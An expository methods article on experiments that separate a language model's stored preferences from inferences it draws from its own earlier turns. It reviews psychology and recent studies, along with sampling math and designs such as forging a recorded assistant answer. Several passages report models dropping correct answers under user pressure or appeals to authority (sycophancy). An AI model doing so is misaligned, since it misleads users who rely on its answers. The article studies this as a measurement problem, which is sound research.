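# Experiments that separate a language model's stored preferences from what it infers about itself in context

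## What the two explanations say and how a chat transcript works

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, state preferences when asked, such as which of two tasks they would rather do, which policy they favour, or which answer they stand by. A stated preference may have been stored in the model during training, or the model may be inferring it on the spot from the conversation so far. Both can produce the same words, so researchers need experiments to tell them apart. Many of the designs come from social psychology, though researchers can do things to a language model that no psychologist could do to a person.

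Suppose someone offers a model a choice between summarising a rental contract (option A) and writing a short poem about a harbour (option B). The model answers "B". When asked why, it says that a poem leaves room for invention, while contract summaries are mostly mechanical. When pressed further, it sticks to B.

One explanation is that training gave the model a tendency to favour creative work. This is a *stored preference*, which is fixed in the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and favours one option regardless of what earlier turns contain. If this explanation is right, the model should pick the poem in most new conversations, and it should still lean towards the poem if someone edited the transcript to falsely show that it had picked the contract.

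The other explanation is *contextual self-inference*, which means treating one's own earlier turns as evidence of what one prefers or believes. The model may have picked B almost at random. But when the user asks why, the transcript already shows that the assistant chose the poem, so the model infers that the assistant probably likes poems. If it had picked the contract, it would have explained just as fluently that contracts reward precision.

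Both explanations can be true of the same conversation. Choosing B and defending B are separate outputs, so a stored preference could produce the choice while self-inference produces the reasons. The model could also express a weak stored preference more strongly once the transcript shows that it acted on that preference. An experiment therefore usually has to estimate how much each process contributes and at which step, which can't be done from a single transcript.

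### Bem and Festinger

The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people often learn what they think or feel in the same way, by inferring it from what they do. The theory applies only to the extent that their internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable" (Bem, quoted in Greenwald, 1975). Someone who has never considered whether they like jazz may notice that they bought three jazz records this year and conclude that they do, whereas someone with a toothache can feel the pain without looking for evidence in their behavior. When the cues are weak, a person is in roughly the same position as an outside observer. Bem tested this idea by asking observers to guess other people's attitudes. People also take the circumstances into account, so praising a product for a large fee gives them little evidence that they like it.

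In a language model, the counterpart of the "internal cue" is whatever the weights contribute to the answer. If Bem's condition also holds for models, earlier turns should affect an answer more when the model's stored preference on the question is weaker.

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance assumes that a person already holds a belief. If they publicly state the opposite, the inconsistency makes them uncomfortable, and changing the belief relieves the discomfort. Bem's theory requires neither the discomfort nor the prior belief.

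Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, put the amount of dissonance in a rough formula. Let D be the sum of everything that clashes with the public statement and C the sum of everything that fits with it, including any reward for making it. Total dissonance is then a function of

D / (D + C).

A bigger reward raises C and so lowers the total. This leads to the counterintuitive prediction that the less people receive for saying something they do not believe, the more they should come to believe it.

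To test this, they had Stanford students spend half an hour loading and emptying a tray of spools with one hand, and another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then hired some of the students, for either one dollar or twenty, to tell the next participant (actually an accomplice) that the session had been fun. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group each student belonged to asked them to rate the tasks from −5 to +5. The control group, who told nobody anything, averaged −0.45, the twenty-dollar group −0.05, and the one-dollar group +1.35. Each group had only twenty students, so these averages are imprecise, but the difference between the two paid groups was significant at the .03 level.

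Bem's theory predicts the same ordering without any discomfort. A student who praised the pegs for a dollar can conclude that they must have been all right, while one who took twenty dollars has a better explanation in the money. Psychologists looked for a case where the two theories predicted different results. One candidate was to remind people of their original attitude first, which should increase the change according to dissonance theory and reduce it according to Bem's. But Greenwald argued that the two theories cannot yield unequivocally contradictory predictions.

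Work on language models can proceed without settling that old dispute, because the question here is whether a stated preference was already in the weights. Still, dissonance requires a prior attitude that conflicts with the behaviour. If a model had no measurable preference on a matter and then shifts towards its recorded choice, dissonance is a poor description of the shift.

### Weights, context and role tags

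A language model's weights and context determine what it writes next. The weights, typically billions of numbers, stay the same while people use the model and change only if a developer trains it further. The *context* is all the text the model receives before it answers, including earlier turns and instructions. A stored preference has to be in the weights, and anything particular to one conversation has to be in the context.

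The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a context, it computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The software running the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the context. This process repeats until the answer is complete.

For the choice between A and B, suppose the answer is a single letter and the scores are z_A and z_B. Ignoring all other tokens, the probability of B is

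P(B) = exp(z_B / T) / (exp(z_A / T) + exp(z_B / T)),

where T is the "temperature", a setting that controls how much chance enters. If B's score is higher by 0.2 and T is 1, B comes out about 55 times in 100. At a temperature of 0.5 it comes out about 60 times. As T approaches zero it comes out every time. So one "B" could reflect a lean of almost any size, and a run of identical answers at temperature zero could still conceal a lean barely better than even.

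A language model receives a chat as one long sequence of text, in which *role tags* mark where each turn begins and whether it is the user's or the assistant's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns. A developer who uses the API, the interface through which programs send text to a model, supplies the earlier turns along with the new question.

According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, earlier assistant messages do not have to come from Claude, so a developer can fill them with any text. The model has no separate record of what it wrote, so apart from clues in the wording and style, the role tag is its only evidence that it wrote a given turn.

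Nor does the model keep the conversation between one answer and the next. By default the program sends Anthropic the full history again with every request, and OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request to its models as "independent and stateless". The chat application does the remembering. When the user types "why?", the application sends back the original question, the answer "B" and the new question together, and the model reads all of it as if for the first time. Write q₁ and q₂ for the two questions, a₁ and a₂ for the two answers, and θ for the weights. The second answer is then a draw from

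P(a₂ | q₁, a₁, q₂; θ).

Any deliberation behind the choice of a₁ that was not written out is missing from this expression. The model that explains the choice has the text and the same weights as the model that made the choice.

### What an edit leaves behind

An experimenter can change the recorded answer from "B" to "A" before sending the transcript back to the model. The result is an *edited history*. If a₁* is the altered answer, the model samples its next reply from P(a₂ | q₁, a₁*, q₂; θ), which does not include the original answer a₁.

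The same holds inside the model. As it processes text, the model computes intermediate numbers called activations. In an ordinary chat model, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a change at one point alters the computation from there onward. Providers often cache the results for an unchanged opening stretch of text, and Anthropic notes that adding a message at the end leaves the cached part valid. An edit further back forces the service to recompute everything after it. What remains in the cache comes from text before the edit, so it cannot contain the deleted answer. The model therefore has no memory of picking the poem, whereas a person told that they picked the contract might.

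If an experimenter changes only the letter recording the model's choice, the model can still find the original choice in the surrounding text. A follow-up question such as "why did you pick the poem?" would contradict the new letter, so the experimenter has to change the question too.

Some products keep information outside the visible transcript. Memory features in consumer chat applications can add notes from past conversations to a new one, so a *fresh session* has to mean a new conversation with no earlier turns and memory features switched off. For developers, OpenAI lets a program store a conversation on its servers or continue from an earlier response by giving that response's identifier, and Anthropic is testing message threads that hold a conversation for a short time. If an experimenter edits a local copy of the transcript but the program continues from the stored one, the edit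 does not change what the model receives.

Hidden reasoning makes these experiments harder. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the developer cannot read it in full. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude's reasoning comes back as an encrypted block, with at most a summary written by a different model, and the developer's program returns the block unchanged on later turns. Developers cannot turn this feature off in several models, including Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's interface also returns encrypted reasoning by default, and some OpenAI models can use the reasoning from earlier turns when they write the next one.

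Whether old reasoning stays in the context varies by model and has changed over time. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* described a system that automatically removed previous reasoning before later turns. Under the rule in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the newest models return an error if a developer changes anything before a retained block of reasoning. Developers can avoid the error by choosing to have the affected blocks removed. The rule covers every account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but only accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 models. Anthropic introduced it to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models, but it also affects experiments that edit the conversation history.

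Experiments that change a model's earlier answer can go wrong whether its reasoning is kept or dropped. If the reasoning is kept, the changed answer may follow an argument for the original one. The rule as Anthropic describes it concerns text before a reasoning block, so changing "B" to "A" immediately after the last block might not raise an error, even though the argument for B remains. If the reasoning is dropped, the model loses whatever led it to B and has only the letter to interpret. This is close to Bem's condition of weak internal cues, and it could make self-inference look more common than it is when the reasoning is available.

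It is sensible to remove earlier reasoning from both the edited and unedited histories, so that the edit is the only difference between them. Researchers can run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) themselves and control every token it receives.

### Erasing, replaying and forging

Festinger and Carlsmith could not put the same student through the boring hour twice, once for a dollar and once for twenty, because the student would remember the first session. They needed separate groups and had to trust that random assignment had made the groups alike. They also discarded 11 of their 71 students, some for suspecting the purpose of the payment, others for refusing it or telling the accomplice the truth, and one for demanding her phone number so that he could explain later. Seven of the 11 came from the one-dollar group, which is a concern because the experiment depends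 on comparing that group with the others.

An experimenter can erase a language model's memory of an earlier choice by deleting that turn from the transcript. The experimenter can then ask the same question with and without the turn, using the same weights, and any systematic difference between the answers is an effect of that turn.

The experimenter can just as easily replay a moment by sending an identical context a hundred times. Counting how often the model picks B gives an estimate of the probability that it will. In a version of the 1959 study, the two transcripts could match word for word except for the size of the payment. All hundred answers come from one model, though, so the experimenter has to test other models to generalise to them.

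Forging a past choice is easier with a language model than with a person. Psychologists who study choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they never made, have to swap the chosen item without the subject noticing, while an experimenter with API access only has to type a different letter into an assistant turn. Some current interfaces limit which turns callers can write. Anthropic no longer lets them write the opening words of the reply in progress on models later than Claude 4.5, but they can still write the assistant's earlier messages. Editing the transcript doesn't change the weights, so any preference stored in training remains and can still counter the forged record's effect on the model's answers.

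## State the rival explanations and what each predicts

Three other explanations fit the transcript in which the model chose the harbour poem and defended it. Researchers who ignore them will attribute their effects to stored preference or self-inference.

*Content carry-over* is a shift in the model's answers towards text in the context, regardless of who the transcript names as its author. For example, a paragraph about how much room a poem leaves for invention may pull later answers towards poems even if a stranger wrote it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as the change from p(y | x, ∅), the probability of answer y to question x with no prior context, to p(y | x, c), the probability after some context c has built up. The definition includes context from ordinary reading and research, where nobody is trying to persuade the model.

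*Copying* is a simpler process in which the model answers "B" because "B" followed the previous question, without evaluating the options again.

*Sycophancy* means shifting an answer towards what the user seems to want. A user who asks the model to explain its choice may seem to want a defence of it, and a sycophantic model will supply one. Sycophancy also predicts that the model would drop the poem if the user had sounded disappointed, so the exact wording of the follow-up question matters a lot.

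In a friendly conversation, all five explanations predict that the model will stick to the poem, so seeing it do so favours none of them. A longer conversation doesn't help, because twenty turns in praise of poetry also give the model more text to copy, carry over or draw inferences from.

Hiding the earlier answer is a first step towards separating the rival explanations. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then asked for a final answer, either leaving the first answer in the transcript or replacing it with "xx". The second prompt also contained advice, supposedly from another language model, that agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden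 and 13.1% when it was visible. With the answer visible and the advice blank, it never changed its answer. So a good part of the persistence came from the visible answer, though this comparison doesn't show whether Gemma copied the letter, drifted towards it or treated it as its own view.

### A model on the log-odds scale

It helps to write the explanations as terms in one equation:

L = S + C·x + O·x·o + P·u

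L is the *log-odds* of choosing the poem, ln(P(B) / P(A)), the natural logarithm of the probability of one option divided by the probability of the other. Zero means an even chance, +1 means about 73% and −1 about 27%. In terms of the scores from which a model samples its answer, L equals (z_B − z_A) / T, so the temperature has to stay the same across conditions. The other symbols are:

- S is the log-odds in a fresh session with no hint from the user. It measures the stored preference.
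- x is the stance shown earlier in the context: +1 for the poem, −1 for the contract, and 0 if the experimenter hides it.
- C is the size of content carry-over, the shift that a visible stance produces whoever gets the credit for it.
- o is 1 if the transcript attributes that stance to the model and 0 if it does not.
- O is the *ownership effect*, the extra shift that appears when the same text is presented as the model's own.
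- u is the stance the user seems to want: +1 for the poem, −1 for the contract, 0 if the user gives no sign.
- P is the size of the sycophantic shift.

Suppose the user gives no sign, so u is 0. Changing the record from the contract to the poem then moves L by 2C if the record is attributed to someone else and by 2(C + O) if it is attributed to the model. O is half the difference between those two shifts. Self-inference belongs under O because a model can learn about itself only from a stance it takes to be its own.

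The experimenter should assign x at random instead of using the model's own answer. In an unedited conversation, the recorded answer is usually the one that S already favours. The recorded answer and the stored preference are then correlated across questions, so the experimenter can mistake a strong stored preference for a strong effect of the record.

Copying has no term of its own, so it will inflate C, or O if the model copies mainly from assistant turns. One remedy is to leave the recorded "B" in place and ask again with the options relabelled, so that the poem is A and the contract is B. A model that favours poems should now answer "A", while one that copies the letter will answer "B". If the experimenter relabels a random half of the trials, they can add a term K·k and estimate K separately, where k is +1 if the recorded letter now stands for the poem and −1 if it stands for the contract.

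A model might also copy the word "poem", which relabelling won't catch. The experimenter can test for this with a related question that shares no wording with the original, such as whether the model would rather invent a bedtime story or check an invoice. If the answer to this question shifts, copying can't be the cause. If it doesn't shift, the result is harder to interpret, since a model might infer a taste for verse that does not extend to bedtime stories.

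Kumaran and colleagues tried another way to rule out copying. They asked a model which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task chosen so that it would always answer correctly, and then replaced its recorded answer with the wrong one. They reasoned that a model that merely copied would keep the wrong answer. The model changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the record showed its real answer. This is good evidence against blind copying, though the model still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. It is weaker evidence that K is zero, because S is so large on a question this easy that it would outweigh a moderate tendency to copy. The same tendency could decide a choice between a poem and a contract.

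Simple addition is an assumption, but it has some support. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions the way a certain persona would, for instance a narcissist. They combined this with steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. They modelled the log-odds of an answer in keeping with the persona as

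a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the strength of the steering, b the starting log-odds, N the number of examples, and a, γ and α are fitted constants. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98.

Here b corresponds to S, and L is b plus a shift from the examples. Because of the exponent, each further example adds less than the one before, so ten earlier answers should count for less than ten times one answer. The example answers were in the assistant's own turns, so γ combines C and O. The good fit therefore supports adding the effect of context to a starting preference, but it doesn't establish that the effects of content and ownership add together.

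The coding may also be wrong to assume that +1 and −1 have equal and opposite effects. When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it would have moved an ideal Bayesian reasoner's, while supporting advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far. If a record or a user's wish has a similarly lopsided effect, assuming symmetry will bias the estimate of S. With enough data, comparing +1 and −1 separately with 0 is safer.

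### Predictions

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work. "No lean" means that the choice stays near even.

| Manipulation | Stored preference | Self-inference | Content carry-over | Copying | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in a fresh session | Poem | No lean | No lean | No lean | No lean |
| Change the model's recorded answer to the contract | Poem | Contract | Contract | Contract | No lean, unless the user seems to approve of the record |
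| Credit that changed answer to someone else | Poem | No lean | Contract | Contract, or no lean if the model copies only assistant turns | No lean |
| Record the poem as "B", then swap the letters | Poem | Poem | Poem | Contract | No lean |
| Record the poem, then ask a related question | Creative task | Creative task | Creative task, perhaps weakly | No lean | No lean |
| Hide the earlier answer and hint that the user wants the contract | Poem | No lean | Contract, if the hint dwells on it | No lean | Contract |

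Real models will rarely match a single column, so the useful result of an experiment is an estimate of S, C, O and P with a margin of error on each.

The estimates also depend on the material. Kumaran and colleagues repeated their test after telling Gemma that the visible answer came from a different language model of similar size. Gemma changed its answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, and the difference was not significant. In the equation, C was close to zero and the ownership effect accounted for nearly all of the effect.

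Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, found almost the reverse. They gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions, kept the questions each model got right, and then showed it an argument for a wrong option. When the argument had no named author, the models abandoned the right answer 48.7% of the time on average. Adding a note that the model had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised this rate by 7.1 points on average, and the rate rose for all seven models. Here, being credited with the argument made a model less likely to keep its answer, because the argument was against that answer.

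The most likely reason for the difference is that Gemma saw a single letter, which contains almost nothing to carry over, while these models read up to ten sentences of reasoning. An experimenter can't assume that a value of C from one study holds for another.

Sycophancy is hard to separate from carry-over, because users usually have to mention what they want in order to express a wish for it. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compared several kinds of pressure on models that handle images as well as text. In a single turn, a bare statement of the wrong answer moved the models 57.91% of the time on average, an appeal to authority 45.11% and an appeal to what other people think 39.78%. If deference alone explained these results, we would expect the appeal to authority to move the models more often than the bare statement. Some of what the paper counts as sycophancy may be an effect of mentioning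 the wrong answer.

Other results suggest that who makes a suggestion does affect the model's answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, kept the question and the suggested answer fixed and varied only how they introduced the suggestion. The neutral version asked the model to consider another option, the assertive version said that the user believed it was correct, and the authoritative version credited it to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Models generally switched more often as the claimed authority rose. Some of this switching may be reasonable, since a physician's opinion is evidence about a diagnosis. Questions about the model's own tastes avoid this problem, because a physician's opinion isn't evidence about whether the model would rather write a poem. To separate C from P, experimenters can mention both options equally often in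 the user's message and vary only which one the user favours.

### The scale trap

A forged record will almost always change a language model's weak preferences more than its strong ones when the change is measured in percentages, even if Bem's idea is wrong. This comparison is therefore a poor test of Bem's condition of weak internal cues.

Suppose a record pushes every answer towards the contract by 1 in log-odds. A model that picks the poem 50% of the time starts at L = 0 and drops to −1, which is 27%. A model that picks the poem 95% of the time starts at ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 and drops to 1.94, which is about 87.5%. The same push lowers the weak preference by 23 points and the strong one by less than 8. Near any probability p, a small shift in log-odds changes the percentage in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%.

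Guo and colleagues measured each model's uncertainty by asking the same question up to 100 times, then offered a new wrong option and recorded how often the model switched to it. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7.0% of the time when all its earlier answers had agreed and 77.2% of the time when they had not. Guo and colleagues argue that if sycophancy were the only cause, switching should not depend on uncertainty. But a sycophantic push of constant size on the log-odds scale would also produce more switching on the uncertain questions. Guo and colleagues also describe 100 matching answers as "absolute certainty", but a model with a 3% chance of answering differently each time would still give 100 matching answers in about one run out of twenty. Uncertainty may well have an effect of its own, but comparing the percentages doesn't establish it.

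The figures from *Who Flips?* change in a similar way when converted to log-odds. Telling the model that it wrote the argument raised the flip rate from 97.3% to 97.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.8% to 80.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. In percentage points, the effect on the larger model is nine times as big. In log-odds, the effects are about 0.21 and 0.27, which hardly differ given the uncertainty in the small model's figures. Qwen3.5-4B stands out on either scale, with a rise of 18.7 points or 1.0 in log-odds. The conversion is rough because Nikeghbal and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, so their rates count how many questions flipped and give little information about how close the others came.

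Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that a response probability matters only for what it reveals about an underlying quantity, so researchers have to specify how the two are related. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, showed how easily researchers draw wrong conclusions about forgetting and ageing when they leave this relation unspecified.

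The choice of scale can reverse a conclusion. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan simulated a company whose mentoring scheme cut resignations from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff. The scheme had a much larger effect on on-site staff when measured in percentage points, but a larger effect on remote staff when measured in log-odds. They recommend reporting results on both scales.

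Log-odds are a good main scale for language models because, at a temperature of 1, they are the difference between two scores that the model computes. But equal steps in score may not be equal steps in strength of preference. A fair test of Bem's condition checks whether O, measured in log-odds, shrinks as S moves away from zero in either direction, and whether C shrinks just as much. If C does shrink as much, weak preferences are easier to move with any text, and self-perception isn't needed to explain the result. The evidence would be stronger if the effect changed direction, for example if the forged record pulled weak preferences towards it and pushed strong ones away, because no rescaling that keeps the order of the probabilities can remove such a pattern.

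### What an ownership effect leaves open

A clearly positive O shows that attribution matters, but a model could produce one without inferring anything about itself. It may rate itself as a better source than an anonymous author. Kumaran and colleagues reduced this problem by describing the other model as similar in size, though Gemma could still have trusted its own answer more. On factual questions, that trust would raise O even in a model with no tendency to defend its past choices.

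A model might also keep every speaker consistent, including the assistant. Language models learn to continue text, and in most text a character who prefers poems on one page still prefers them on the next. A model that continues the assistant in character, like any other speaker, will stick to the assistant's recorded choices and produce a positive O. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a scripted argument in which two language models take opposite sides on whether they are conscious. As the model played each role, its internal representations of which statements are factual flipped back and forth. The paper attributes its findings to role-playing rather than a deeper change in what the model knows or believes.

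Kumaran and colleagues interpret their result as a drive for self-consistency, but a general tendency to keep any speaker consistent would fit their data equally well. Distinguishing these explanations requires a test in which the model continues another speaker's turns.

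## Measure the preference in fresh sessions

The most direct way to estimate S, the stored preference on the log-odds scale, is to ask the question in many fresh sessions and count the answers.

### What a reset can show

Suppose a model defends the harbour poem for twenty turns, then picks the contract when the user opens a new conversation. With memory switched off, nothing from the first conversation is in the new context, so the architecture nearly guarantees this reset. All five explanations predict it, so the reset alone can't distinguish between them or show that the model never had a preference.

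What matters is where the answers reset to and how widely they spread. If a model picks option A with probability p in each fresh session, two sessions agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If a model picks one of two options with probability 0.8 in fresh sessions, two independent answers will match 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04). If the same model's answers match 98% of the time within one conversation, its fresh-session preference can't explain that, because the probability would have to be about 0.99. The extra agreement suggests that the conversation history affects the answers, but it could come from copying or content carry-over just as easily as from self-inference.

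This calculation applies to one question at a time. Suppose a model always picks the creative task on half the questions and picks it 60% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 80%, but two fresh sessions agree 76% of the time. An experimenter who used the average would expect 68% agreement and wrongly attribute the extra 8 percentage points to the conversation history.

The temperature also has to match, since lowering it from 1 to 0.5 would turn an 80% preference into a 94% preference and raise the agreement between two sessions to 89%.

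### Running the sessions

The experimenter should fix the model version and temperature, switch memory off, and record any system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the conversation). *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends using the API rather than web interfaces and warns about caching. If a service returns a saved answer to identical requests, thirty sessions provide only one independent answer.

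The interface can greatly affect how consistent a model's ratings are across sessions. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) compared ratings of metaphors from two independent sessions. GPT-4o mini's familiarity ratings for English metaphors correlated at 0.99 between sessions through the API, but only at 0.68 through the ChatGPT interface.

A temperature of 1 is a sensible default because it shows how much the answers vary between runs. *Mind the Gap* (2026) measured models' stated values at temperature zero and described the rankings as highly stable across identical runs. That stability comes largely from the temperature setting, so it is little evidence of a strong preference. Retesting is still necessary at temperature zero because rounding differences and unannounced model updates can change the answers.

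Repeating one prompt many times gives a precise estimate for that prompt only. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) measured cultural values in a model called JEV. It found that repeated calls returned nearly identical answers, so it did not count them as independent observations. Once the estimate for one wording is reasonably steady, new wordings and new items add more information than further repeats.

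### Position, letters and wording

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has a good design to copy. Models chose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. For each kind of item, each model saw 200 pairs in both orders, with 50 paraphrases of the question for each order, for a total of 20,000 comparisons.

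Models had some clear and repeatable leanings, such as favouring larger numbers 70–79% of the time, but the order of the options also affected their choices. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first baby name 82% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini showed almost no position effect for names but picked the first city only 39% of the time. An experimenter therefore can't measure a model's position effect on one kind of question and use it to correct the results on another.

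Showing both orders separates the two effects. Let L₁ be the log-odds of choosing the poem when it comes first and L₂ the log-odds when it comes second. If position adds a fixed amount F in the first case and subtracts it in the second, then

S = (L₁ + L₂) / 2 and F = (L₁ − L₂) / 2.

*DIAL* (2026) uses a logistic model of this kind to remove order effects from language models that judge other models' answers.

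Suppose a model picks the poem 95% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.94 and 0, so their average, S, is 1.47, which corresponds to a probability of 81%. Averaging the percentages directly would give 72.5%.

F cannot be identified from only one order of the options. When *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) replayed 493 identical requests to JEV, the same option won 98.6% of the time. But reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, and the direction of the changes differed between the two studies.

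Averaging over both orders has its own weakness, which *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) calls position lock. The paper tested nine models on 18 dilemmas with no clearly right answer and swapped the labels on half the trials. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" 20 times out of 20 under both labellings, so its average was exactly 50%, the same as a model with no preference between the two options.

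In such a case, the experimenter can learn very little about S from the data. Suppose the pull towards the letter B is 6 in log-odds and the pull towards the poem is 1. With 20 trials under each labelling, there is more than an 80% chance that the model will answer "B" all 40 times, and the experimenter will then estimate S as zero.

Won and colleagues recommend reporting how many items get the same majority letter under both labellings. Opus gave the same majority letter on 61% of the dilemmas through a command-line program, 39% through the plain API and 22% with reasoning enabled. With 20 trials per labelling, a model with no preference would do this on about 34% of items by chance. The 61% therefore suggests that Opus favoured a letter regardless of which option it labelled, while the 39% is hard to distinguish from indifference. Letting the model reason first can help reduce this bias,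 as can asking it to name the task instead of giving a letter.

*GYROval* (2026) cites evidence that models can favour an option's label more than its place in the list. To separate the two effects, an experimenter can present the poem first as A, first as B, second as A and second as B equally often.

Paraphrases need care because a small change in wording can alter the question. One of Blumer and colleagues' 50 wordings asked which option the model "would put first", and the model overwhelmingly gave the one that came first alphabetically. It is best to remove wordings like this before collecting data, since removing them afterwards lets the experimenter choose the result. In all 21 distributions that Blumer and colleagues tested, answers also varied more between ordinary paraphrases than chance would explain.

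*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) sampled preferences about flights, restaurants and products from nine open-weight models, and the choice of model influenced the results more than the wording did. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) helps to reconcile this result with studies in which wording mattered more. Answers to 62 official and paraphrased questionnaire items correlated at 0.79 to 0.97, but a model's estimated ideological position could still change substantially. A paraphrase may preserve a model's ranking of many items while changing its overall score, so an experimenter who needs S for a particular choice should report the spread of S across wordings as well as its average.

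### The system prompt and the task

The surrounding task can change the answer more than a paraphrase does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare countries, for instance on which had better "vibes". The models did this either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced a significant shift in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10%. Changing the temperature did so in 5%, about the rate that chance alone would produce at the usual significance threshold.

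In a second experiment, models chose between outcomes such as receiving money and saving lives. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. But the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another varied by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair.

Trhlik and colleagues argue against treating the version with no stated task as the model's real preference. Asking the question without a task led to formal, hedged reasoning much like that for a school essay, and all five models ranked wealthier "Global North" countries higher in this version than they did on average across the tasks. A missing system prompt is likewise one condition among several, so the experimenter should run the sessions without one, with a plain one and with a few that set different tasks, then report S for each. If the poem wins under all of them, the preference is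 much less likely to depend on a particular framing.

### Many short conversations against one long one

Vo, Taesiri and colleagues compared fresh sessions directly with a continuing conversation. In *B-score* (2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, they asked eight models 36 multiple-choice questions. They put each question to a model 30 times in separate sessions and 30 times in a row within one conversation, shuffling the options every time, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The B-score of an answer a is

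B-score(a) = P_single(a) − P_multi(a),

the answer's frequency in separate sessions minus its frequency within the conversation.

GPT-4o answered 7 in about 70% of separate sessions when asked for a random digit, but used all ten digits about equally in a long conversation. On random-choice questions with four options, it gave its favourite answer 77% of the time in separate sessions and 29% in a long conversation. On questions about its preferences, the rate fell from 89% to 68%. Across the eight models, the average B-score of the favourite answer was +0.41 for random choices and +0.27 for preferences.

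In this experiment, a visible history made the models less consistent, whereas self-inference predicts that they would stick to their earlier answers. The design may have caused this. Vo and colleagues kept the question identical so that any change would come from the model seeing its previous answers, but a user who asks the same thing thirty times may seem to want a different answer, especially when asking for a random digit. The result shows that history can make answers either more or less consistent, and it doesn't rule out self-inference in conversations where nobody repeats the question.

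Vo and colleagues also interpret a B-score near zero as a sign of a genuine preference when the model gives the answer often, but strong self-inference can produce the same score. If a model picks the poem over the contract 80% of the time at first and then always repeats its first choice, about eight in ten conversations will be all poem and two all contract. The poem's average frequency is 80% both in fresh sessions and across these conversations, so its B-score is zero, even though the history determines every answer after the first. To detect this, the experimenter has to check how consistent the answers are within each conversation as well as the average across conversations.

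Asking different questions avoids awkward repetition. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) describes a 200-session experiment in which models answered the same sequence of questions either in one continuous conversation or in a new conversation for each question. The two conditions differ in their entire conversation history, so hiding only the earlier answer gives a closer baseline for measuring that answer's effect.

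### The model and the instance

Two fresh sessions can differ because the model reasoned differently in each before answering. Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They distinguish a model, which is a set of weights, from an instance, which is those weights together with a particular text in the context.

They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 cases to judge in three areas: whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and how a social science experiment would turn out. For each of 30 cases per area, they had the model write five separate passages of reasoning. After each passage they asked five times, independently, for a probability, which made 750 answers per model in each area. They then split the variation within each case into two parts and computed the intraclass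 correlation

ρ = V_between / (V_between + V_within),

where V_between is the variance between passages and V_within the variance among answers that follow the same passage. The result was typically around 0.5, so the sampled reasoning accounted for about half the variation.

A further test used some of a model's answers to predict others. Answers given after one passage predicted, with some success, those given after a different passage on the same case, which suggests that instances of one model tend to share beliefs. Predictions were generally better when both sets of answers followed the same passage.

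These were beliefs about facts, and the split may be different for preferences. An experimenter can still use the same design for preferences. The experimenter asks a model to compare the two writing tasks without choosing, samples several such comparisons, and then asks for a choice several times after each. The design requires a model whose reasoning the experimenter can see and replay.

For a two-way choice, two answers that follow the same text agree with probability

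1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0, this is the 68% from the earlier example. It rises to 84% with ρ = 0.5 and reaches 98% when ρ is about 0.94. A high ρ means the model largely settles its choice while it reasons. It doesn't show that the model treats the reasoning as evidence about itself, because a passage that praises poetry could have the same effect through content carry-over.

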